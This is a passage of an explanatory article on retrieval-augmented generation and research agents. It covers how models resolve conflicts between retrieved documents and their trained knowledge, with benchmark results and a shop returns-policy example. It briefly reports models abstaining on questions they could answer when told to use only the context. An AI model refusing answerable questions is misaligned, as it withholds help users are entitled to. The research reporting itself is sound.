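# Retrieval-augmented generation and research agents: what goes wrong when documents conflict with what the model already knows

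## How do these systems combine documents with what the model already knows?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state without any document because training stored it in those weights. The model's context is all the text it receives when it answers, including instructions, retrieved passages, tool output and earlier turns. Companies and search services use RAG because parametric knowledge doesn't extend past the training data, and because that data seldom includes a firm's private files. A research agent extends RAG by having a language model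 repeatedly search, open documents and decide what to do next before it answers or writes a report.

The documents can conflict with the parametric knowledge. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 14 days. The limit was 30 days until last year, and the old policy is still in the shop's files. Many other shops allow 30 days, so the model's training makes 30 the likely answer before it reads any documents. A customer asks the shop's assistant how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The right answer is 14 days. This limit is a local rule, meaning a rule, definition or procedure that holds in one organisation, document set or task and may differ from what is usual elsewhere.

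### From a file to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits every document into passages, because a search over short stretches of text can find the few sentences that matter, and because whole documents would soon fill the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under its present name and cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Newer systems use longer passages that overlap. OpenAI's documentation for file search in its Assistants interface gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a search system for research agents, uses passages of up to 1,024 tokens and starts a new one every 768. The cuts can separate related information. If "replaced in January" appears at the top of the old returns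 policy and the 30-day sentence falls in a later passage, a search can return the sentence without the notice.

The system finds passages that match a question through keyword search, embedding search, or both. Keyword search usually uses BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The system then picks the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector. Embedding search can match "send the shoes back" to a page headed "Returns", which BM25 would miss.

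Keyword search (BM25) and embedding search each do better on some tasks. Lewis and colleagues found embedding search far better on questions that people had typed into Google (44.0% exact answers against 31.8% with BM25), while BM25 did slightly better on a fact-checking task full of names. Keyword search may have a larger advantage on company files. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 questions about roughly 500,000 synthetic documents from an invented technology company. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the answers for each search method, and it answered 68.8% correctly with BM25 and 51.4% with embedding search. An agent that explored the files with ordinary command-line tools reached 60.6%. BM25 stayed ahead (44.8% to 32.8%) even on questions phrased to avoid the wording of the documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding search probably did worse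 because embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few project codenames and internal acronyms. Commercial systems often run both searches and merge the two ranked lists, and OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes how developers can set how much each list counts.

A slower and more precise model may then rerank the candidates. Vuong and colleagues fetch 300 passages by embedding and keep about 10. Their reranker gives every token of the query and every token of the passage its own vector, $h_i$ and $v_j$, finds the best match in the passage for each query token, and adds up those matches:

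$$s(q,p)=\sum_i \max_j \; h_i^{\top} v_j$$

The score measures relevance, which does not distinguish a rule in force from one that is not. Both returns policies are about returns, shoes and days. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in embeddings by writing a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each of 5,000 Wikidata facts. All three kinds of sentence overlapped in a single cluster in the smaller of two common embedding models, and separated only partially in the larger one. A simple linear projection could be trained to separate paraphrases from contradictions, so the embeddings carry some information about agreement, but an ordinary similarity search does not isolate it.

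The surviving passages go into the prompt with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates failures where the search never found a passage from the gold document (the one that human or benchmark labels mark as containing the answer), failures where the text containing the answer was left out of the final context, and failures where the model had that text and still answered wrongly. In that study, fetching more passages reduced search failures, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. A larger set of passages is more likely to include the 14-day policy, but also the 30-day one.

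### The original formula, and what replaced it

Lewis and colleagues built the retriever and the generator into one probabilistic model. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a passage, and $y$ an answer consisting of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$. The retriever assigns each passage a probability $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, which grows with the inner product of the two vectors. The generator, a model called BART with 400 million parameters, assigns each token a probability $p_\theta$ given the question, one passage and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is a sum over the top $k$ passages:

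$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In effect, the probability of an answer is a weighted average across the passages, with the weights set by the retriever. In the shop example, using invented numbers, the retriever gives the old policy a weight of 0.6 and the current one 0.4. Given the old policy, the generator answers "30" with probability 0.95. Given the current policy, it answers "14" with probability 0.8 and "30" with probability 0.2, because its parameters favour "30". The total probability of "30" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. The formula separates the two sources of this wrong answer, with 0.57 coming from the old policy and 0.08 from cases where the generator answers "30" despite having the current one.

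A variant of the model moves the sum over passages inside the product over tokens, so that each token can draw on a different passage. Lewis and colleagues used it to write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages. One passage dominated when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*, but the preference for any one passage faded after the first token of each title. BART on its own could also finish the titles when given only the opening words, so within a single sentence the model used the passages to start each title and its weights to complete it.

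Two more of their results show how much the model's own knowledge and the documents can each contribute. In one test set, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer; a system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero on these. They also asked the same model about 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the index from the matching year, the model named about 70% of leaders correctly. With the outdated 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Replacing the index updated the answers without retraining the model, which is the main attraction of RAG.

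Most systems today have dropped the sum and instead place all the passages in one prompt for a general-purpose model to read together. Ye and colleagues write this as $p(y\mid q,c;\theta)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given the query $q$, the whole context $c$ and the weights $\theta$. The retriever's scores still determine which passages are included and in what order, but they no longer multiply any term in the formula. Vuong and colleagues print the score next to each snippet, but the model may use or ignore it like any other text in the prompt. The network now weighs the passages against one another and against what it learned in training, and no term in the formula measures how much of an answer came from the retrieved passages and how much from the weights.

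### The research agent's loop

A single-step RAG system searches once and then answers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes research agents as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a similar process for the company's own agent, which writes queries, reads results, identifies gaps in its knowledge and searches again. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* includes internal company knowledge and uploaded files among the agent's sources, along with the public web, so an agent can encounter the shop's two policies as easily as a simple assistant can.

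Vuong and colleagues give the loop in a form that shows what the model has before it at each turn. With $I$ for the instructions, $x$ for the question, $y$ for the agent's own outputs and $O$ for what the tools returned, the context at turn $t$ is

$$C_t=[I,\;x,\;y_0,\;O_0,\;\dots,\;y_{t-1},\;O_{t-1}]$$

From this context the model writes its next output. It begins with a sub-query, a request for one piece of information it needs. The search tool returns short snippets, each with a title and a document identifier. If a snippet looks useful but too brief, the model requests more of the surrounding text or, in other systems, opens the full page. The model then decides whether to revise the query and search again or to stop and give a final answer. Because everything stays in the context, an early snippet about a 30-day return period will still be there when the model writes its conclusion twenty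 turns later, along with any remark the model made about it.

Parametric knowledge affects this loop well before the answer, starting with the wording of the query. An agent whose training favours 30 days may search for "30-day return policy", and both keyword and embedding search will then favour the old page. Some retrievers use more than the query. *AgentIR* (2026) argues that a query alone often leaves the searcher's intent unclear, and proposes a retriever that also reads the agent's reasoning. Vuong and colleagues likewise attach any text the agent wrote in the same turn to the query before computing its vector. This gives the search useful background, but a guess in the reasoning can then steer the search even when the query is neutral.

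The agent next chooses which pages to open, based on their titles and a few lines of text. It may favor a page called "Our 30-day guarantee" because the title fits what training would lead the model to expect. The model then has to interpret the page it opens. "Returns within 14 days" doesn't specify whether the days run from purchase or from delivery, and the model will tend to assume whichever reading was common in its training data. In some systems, a second model does part of the interpreting. The Tongyi DeepResearch agent, as Vuong and colleagues describe it, reads web pages through summaries written by an auxiliary model, which has parametric knowledge of its own. The agent can also fill gaps in the evidence from what the model already knows, such as by writing a fluent sentence about sale items when no page covers them.

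A model stops searching when it judges that it has enough evidence. If it expected the answer to be 30 days and the first page confirms that, it may stop too soon. Agents can also search for too long. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), a study of seven agents, found that they often lost track of what they had gathered, went on searching after they had the right answer, and returned to documents they had already seen.

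Developers sometimes try to exclude parametric knowledge by telling the model not to use it. The research-agent prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) instructs the model to refine its queries based on earlier results, to stop only when it has comprehensive evidence, and to base its final answer solely on retrieved documents, not prior knowledge. That last rule could hardly apply to the search itself, since a model needs prior knowledge to write a query or tell a promising title from a useless one.

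### Kinds of conflict

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the usual division of conflicts into three types, based on where the conflicting information comes from. A context-memory conflict is between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, as when the current policy allows 14 days for returns but the weights favour 30. An inter-context conflict is between two passages in the context, such as the current policy and the old one. An intra-memory conflict is within the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes it as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information. For example, without any documents, a model might answer 30 days when asked how long shops allow for returns, but 14 when asked for the deadline for sending back an online order.

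*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types of inter-context conflict: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The shop's two policies are a temporal conflict. Both were true when written, so a check for false statements would not flag the old page. The system needs the date on which each policy applied.

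A single question can involve several of these conflicts at once. When the shop's assistant has both policies in its context, there is an inter-context conflict between them, and one policy also matches what the model learned in training. The type of conflict does not determine which source is correct. When a document conflicts with the model's weights, the document may correctly state a local rule, or it may be a web page that is wrong about something the model learned correctly.

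### Two directions of error

This is why two opposite errors are possible. Memory override is the error of answering from parametric knowledge although a correct document says otherwise. Over-compliance is the error of adopting a wrong or inapplicable document although the model knew better or had better evidence. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave closely related definitions that a program can compute. Let $r(q)$ be the closed-book answer, the one the model gives with no documents and no tools, and let $r(q\mid c)$ be its answer with document $c$ in the context. Then:

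$$\text{prior bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)\text{ wrong}\;\mid\; c\text{ right},\; r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

$$\text{context bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)\text{ wrong}\;\mid\; c\text{ wrong},\; r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

Prior bias corresponds to memory override, and context bias to over-compliance. The fit is not exact, because Wu and colleagues separately count wrong answers that came from neither the document nor the model's closed-book reply. Over-compliance is also broader than context bias. It includes cases where a model follows the superseded policy even though the current one is also in the context, whatever its closed-book answer was.

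Both quantities have to be measured on the same system. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on a test of rejecting wrong documents by ignoring every document. A model that copies whatever it receives would excel on a test made up only of correct documents, but would also repeat any error in other documents. The condition on $r(q)$ matters because a model that repeats a false document about something it never knew has been misinformed but has not given up a correct answer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, therefore count misleading evidence only on questions that each model answered correctly without retrieval.

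Telling a model to answer only from the context guards against one error but can cause others. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model given this instruction and true but off-topic passages abstained every time, even on questions it could answer without documents. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. Abstaining on a general-knowledge question loses a good answer, but it is the right behaviour for the shop. If the search returns only pages about gift cards, "I could not find the returns policy" serves the customer better than a confident answer of "30 days".

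Memory override and over-compliance are both grounding failures, a term for any answer that does not rest on the evidence it should rest on, whether or not it happens to be true. In the shop they and their neighbours would look like this:

| Policy text in the context | Customer's question | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | How long do I have? | 30 days | Memory override |
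| Both policies, the old one marked as replaced | How long do I have? | 30 days, citing the old policy | Over-compliance with a superseded document |
| Current policy | How long do most shops allow? | 14 days | Over-compliance: a local rule applied outside its place |
| Old policy only, with no date | How long do I have? | 30 days | Retrieval failure; the model had no better evidence |
| Current policy, silent on sale items | Does this cover sale items? | Yes, 14 days | Gap filled from parametric knowledge |
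| None | How long do I have? | 14 days | True by luck, with no evidence behind it |

The wrong answer "30 days" appears three times in the table, each time with a different cause and a different remedy. Better search would fix the retrieval failure but not the memory override. A citation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce 30 from its weights and then cite the page that agrees. To find the cause, an engineer can ask the model the same question with no documents, with the current policy alone, and with both the current and old policies. If the model still answers 30 with only the current policy, the old page is not the cause. If it answers 30 only when the old page is included, that page made the difference, though the model's training may have contributed.

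The last ambiguity goes away if the old policy contains a figure that the model is unlikely to give from training alone. If the policy's limit is changed from 30 days to 23, an answer of 23 almost certainly came from the document. Wu and colleagues applied this principle by altering the values in documents with known answers, for instance multiplying drug dosages by factors from 0.1 to 10. They then checked whether the model's answer matched the altered document or the answer it gave without any document.

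## When a document contradicts the model, which one wins?

Most studies of context-memory conflict use the same basic experiment. Researchers ask a model a question with no documents and record its closed-book answer. They then write or edit a passage to support a different answer, put it in the context, and ask again. If the passage changes the shop's policy to 23 days, the assistant can repeat its original answer of 30, switch to 23, or give some other number.

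Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, condensed these outcomes into one number. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substituted answer from the passage, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither source. A model that keeps its answer on 10 questions out of 100, adopts the passage's answer on 30 and gives a third answer on 60 has a ratio of 0.25, the same as a model that splits 25 to 75. A low ratio can also mean that the model never learned the original answer, a problem that *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found clear cases of this. Without a passage, several small models could not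 name the author of any book in the test, so how often they accept a false author reveals little about how they handle conflict.

The ratio also doesn't show which behaviour was right. Longpre and colleagues counted adopting the altered answer as a success because they wanted systems that take up new information. Wu and colleagues counted it as an error (context bias) because the altered documents were false.

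### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one about the First World War, "declared war on Germany" became "declared war on Taiwan". They fine-tuned T5 models to answer from one retrieved passage, then tested each model only on questions it got right with the unaltered text. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, kept its original answer in up to 20% of cases, while one trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%.

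*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) later summarised the result as about 47% across seven models, but the ratio varied widely. For a model trained on Natural Questions, it was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Further training on altered passages brought the ratio close to zero.

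Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models could detect the swapped names from the surrounding text. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a different answer. One passage called Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and described its royal palace. They also checked that each model's closed-book answer was firm. They had the model write out the background to its answer, then asked the question again with that background in front of it, and dropped the question if the answer changed. ChatGPT failed this check on 4.7% of the questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions generated from Wikidata, and the open model Vicuna-33B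 failed it on 16.6%.

The models often kept their answers when the passages had swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had found, but mostly followed the passages when they were fluent. Given two fluent passages on a PopQA question, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7%, GPT-4 8.9% and PaLM2 15.8%. Jeripity Venkata's summary, that about 96% of answers followed the passage, fits ChatGPT and the five open models in the study but is too high for GPT-4 and PaLM2. The same models received both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain the result, although they could in a comparison of ChatGPT with T5.

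Fluency is probably only part of the explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models a one-line false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and compared it with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same kind of claim. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. But when they put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the one-line statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B, an older model, followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In newer model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. Changing only the wording of the question changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

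The number of passages and what they support also matter. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a system trained to read many passages at once had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions. Xie and colleagues found much more resistance when the context also supported the model's own answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer on 65.4% of PopQA questions, and with one passage for its answer and two against, it still did so about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. The shop's old returns page would support the model's answer in the same way, because it also says "30 days".

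### Implausible documents and confident models

Wu and colleagues tested six models on 1,294 questions across six subjects. When the document was wrong and the model's closed-book answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer in about 90% of cases and kept their own in about 4%. Adopting a wrong document's answer (over-compliance) was therefore much more common than keeping a wrong answer despite a correct document (memory override).

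The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the document gave 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg, which was still wrong. Names showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

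Models were also less likely to prefer the document when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the model preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. When GPT-4 was told to use reasonable judgment instead of adhering strictly to the text, it preferred the document less often, and this preference fell more steeply as its confidence rose.

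Resisting odd documents makes sense if most of them are wrong. But a correct local rule can look odd too, and a model may resist a shop's real three-day return policy for the same reason that it resists a dose ten times too high. The ClashEval figures can't show how often models reject correct documents or accept wrong ones in practice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, their data contain far more document errors than a normal collection would.

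The trade-off remained when models received more documents. When Wu and colleagues supplied four additional passages with each question, GPT-4o's rate of following a wrong document over its own correct closed-book answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. But Claude Opus's rate of using a correct document also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### What changes when the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata argues that the conflict studies seemed to contradict one another because they mixed three situations. In the first and simplest, a model reads one document and answers. In the second, the model's own answer is already in the context when the document arrives, as in a conversation. In the third, the task specifies which source to use. According to this account, the quality of the document matters most in the first situation, the strength of the model's knowledge matters most in the second, and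 an instruction about sources can override both.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions, split into equal thirds by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, and made 9,970 calls to five models. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and stated it as fact in one sentence. The models first answered with no document, and then with the contradicting sentence placed before the question. In the main test of memory against document, the models saw a conversation with the answer they had given without a document as an earlier reply, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed. In a smaller experiment with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge.

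| Model | Correct with no document | Followed a lone sentence | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use the document | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
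| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

A single contradicting sentence, with no argument or source to support it, swayed most of the models almost every time. Models followed it less often once they had committed to an answer, but the effect depended on how the experiment created that commitment. When a single message merely told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, it still followed the contradicting sentence 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek's low figure in the conversation test is harder to interpret, because about a quarter of its answers there matched neither the contradicting sentence nor its own earlier answer.

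Commitment itself may not have caused the drop. Unlike the lone sentence, the conversation included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more careful. The model's earlier answer was also in the context, so the new source conflicted with other text as well as with the knowledge in the model's weights. A research agent that has written down an early guess is in the same position when it reads later pages.

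The models generally followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. In the conversation test, Claude followed it on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.6% to 71.0% and Llama from 84.6% to 53.8%, but Gemini hardly changed. In a regression, each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. In the single-message version, Llama also followed the false sentence less often on questions it had first got right (56.6%) than on those it had got wrong (83.0%). The other models showed no significant difference of this kind.

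A fact's popularity may not be the best predictor of resistance in every setting. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a new document more consistently than its popularity did. That is unfortunate for RAG, since changeable facts most need updating from documents. Jeripity Venkata tried to reproduce the effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found that the counts did not predict resistance after controlling for popularity. But that test used PopQA, which consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edits could concern any part of an entry. Both findings may hold in their own domains.

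The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. Every model followed the document's sentence when told to use the document. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same sentence in only 6.1% of cases. Llama and DeepSeek were much worse at following the own-knowledge instruction. That instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the comparison changed more than one thing. The last column appears to leave out answers that matched neither source. The breakdown by popularity implies that this removed about a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's.

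The study has other limits. All the contradictions were invented, and some were impossible, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The questions were short and mostly about films, books and other creative works. A program scored the answers by looking for matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames. The study did not vary the fluency of the documents, so its explanation of the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results rests on their experiments. And since the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, in many of the conflicts both the model's answer and the document's were wrong.

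### The right source depends on the task

In the experiments so far, either the document or the closed-book answer is supposed to win, but some real tasks need both the document and the model's own knowledge. If a customer asks how long they have to return shoes, the assistant should use the shop's policy. If a manager asks whether the policy's 14 days is short for the trade, the assistant also needs some knowledge of other shops.

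Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, held the underlying fact constant and changed the task. They first looked for facts on which a model gave a consistent answer across several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. For each fact they prepared a passage that agreed with the model, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If the model attributes the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos to boulders thrown out by an impact, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars, and an absurd one is an alien dance party. The models then had to do five kinds of task:

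| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Extract a sentence from the passage |
| Context only | Answer from the passage, ignoring what it knows |
| Own knowledge | Answer from what it knows, ignoring the passage |
| Combined | Give the passage's answer and its own |
| RAG | Read two conflicting passages and report both answers |

Conflict made little difference to copying, but on the other tasks all six models did worse when the passage contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, got 89.2% of the own-knowledge questions right when the passage agreed with what it knew, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. On context-only tasks, where it was told to rely on the passage alone, it erred in the opposite direction, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing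 ones.

These results are a reason to be cautious about generalizing from *Three Regimes*, where GPT-5.5 almost always used whichever source the instruction named. The two studies used different models and different materials. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and an explicit warning about errors, while Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages and took the plausible ones from existing collections of real disagreements. Sun, Bai and Dredze also varied the strength of their instructions, which changed overall scores but not the ranking of agreeing, plausible and absurd passages. An instruction about sources clearly helps, but it does not guarantee that the model will keep to the right one when the other is persuasive.

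Sun, Bai and Dredze then tried two ways of making a plausible contradiction more persuasive. One added an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's view. The other repeated the passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Both improved accuracy on context-only tasks, but explanations lowered accuracy on own-knowledge tasks more than repetition did.

One prompt can have both effects because repeating or explaining a passage pushes the model towards it, whether or not the answer should be based on that passage. This corrects memory override when the task depends on the document, but causes over-compliance when it does not. The errors on the RAG task show this push, since repeating the contradicting passage mostly replaced one incomplete answer with the other. When each passage appeared once, 37.4% of the errors gave only the answer the model already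 favoured and 23.1% gave only the contradicting one. After the contradicting passage was repeated, the shares were 14.6% and 48.1%.

Conflict can also distort the scoring of such experiments. Many researchers have a language model judge the answers instead of matching strings, but the judge has parametric knowledge of its own. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In one case, the test model repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, though the task was to answer from the passage. GPT-4o also edited the absurd passages and helped validate the data in *Task Matters*, and Sun, Bai and Dredze acknowledge that its knowledge may have influenced both steps.

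### Do the results carry over to real documents?

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested models with real corrections instead of invented falsehoods. They took six standard question sets, kept the questions that a model got wrong without a document, and then gave the model a genuine passage containing the right answer. The three open models tested repeated their old wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. By this measure, a model's memory rarely overrides a single correct document.

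The systems were still unreliable. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer in 77.0% of cases on average, and in another 21.3% it replaced its old answer with a different wrong one. An experiment that counted only repeats of the old answer as errors would have missed most of the errors. The choice of questions also favoured the documents, because a model that answers wrongly often has only a weak preference for its answer, and Wu and colleagues had found that models give up unconfident answers more easily. Every passage was correct, so the study can't measure over-compliance.

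Kortukov and colleagues did find that old knowledge interferes with reading in one case, when the passage mentions the model's old answer. One passage reported that Coldplay had headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered Beyoncé without the passage, and it gave the same answer after reading it. Across the question sets, the model was between 1 and 11 percentage points more likely to keep its old answer when the passage contained it. To test whether the mention itself was responsible, the researchers added the old answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one question set, Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, up from 0.4%. But when they hid the old answer in passages that already contained it, the error fell only slightly and accuracy did not generally rise, so some of these failures were probably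 plain misreadings.

Company documents often mention the old rule alongside the new one. A returns policy might read "From January the limit is 14 days; it was previously 30." The sentence is correct and complete, but a model that already favours 30 days may still give that as the answer.

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) also allowed for the possibility that the search had missed the right page. They built a dataset called DRUID by collecting 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieving web passages about them, which produced 5,490 claim-passage pairs. They had people label each pair by whether the passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Two models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, judged each claim true, false or undecidable, with and without the passage.

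To compare the effect of passages across models, Hagström and colleagues rescaled the change in each verdict's probability. For a verdict $t$, a claim $C$ and a piece of evidence $E$, the change is

$$\Delta P(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{1-P(t\mid C)} & \text{if the evidence raises } P(t)\\[2ex]\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{P(t\mid C)} & \text{if it lowers } P(t)\end{cases}$$

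If a supporting passage raises the probability of "true" from 0.6 to 0.8, the change counts as 0.5, because the probability rose by half of the possible 0.4. The final score averages the changes over the three verdicts, and a fall in the probability of a verdict that the passage contradicts counts as a gain. A negative score means the model moved away from the passage's position.

Such movement was common in artificial sets, including one built from the materials of Xie and colleagues, but rare in DRUID. The models also made less use of supporting passages in DRUID than the artificial sets would suggest. Conflict was less frequent too. The verdict Llama gave without seeing any documents contradicted 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID, compared with 97% in an artificial set of one-line false facts. DRUID's claims come from fact-checkers, who choose claims that are in doubt, so the rate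 might well be lower still in an ordinary company archive.

The overlap in wording between claim and passage correlated only weakly with how much the models used the passage, and so did references to outside sources, though both features had seemed important in controlled tests. The type of source was a better predictor. Both models followed refuting passages more readily when they came from fact-checking pages, perhaps because those pages address the claim directly and assertively. These are correlations from two small models on one kind of task, and larger models may behave differently.

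About half of the automatically retrieved passages in DRUID took no clear position or did not contain enough information to settle the claim. The standard conflict experiment leaves such passages out because it needs a document with a definite answer that conflicts with the model's. When the document is a page about gift cards or a policy that doesn't mention sale items, the model has to detect that it does not settle the question.

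## What happens inside the model when the two disagree?

Behavioural experiments show which answer a model gives, but not how it reaches that answer. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, the hidden state, for every token in its context, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2, 32 in Pythia-6.9B). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. An attention head moves information between tokens: it gives each earlier token a weight and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of what it reads there to the current token's hidden state. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It compares the hidden state with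 patterns learned in training and, where a pattern matches, adds a vector stored with it. For token $i$ and layer $l$,

$$x_i^{\,l}=x_i^{\,l-1}+a_i^{\,l}+m_i^{\,l}$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $a$ the sum of what the heads add and $m$ what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every token it could write next. Because the layers only add, researchers can estimate how much each head or feed-forward layer contributed to the score of "14" and how much to "30".

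### The return question, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, process a conflict. The context said that the capital of France is Rome, but the models had learned that it is Paris. The researchers switched off parts of the network a few layers at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

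If the shop's question follows the same course, the early feed-forward layers first add associations learned in training to the words' representations, including the association between "returns" and 30 days. Attention heads then carry information about what is being asked to the final token. In the middle and later layers, other heads bring in the candidate answers, some copying "14" from the policy and others extracting "30" from the representation of "returns". Both answers end up in the same hidden state.

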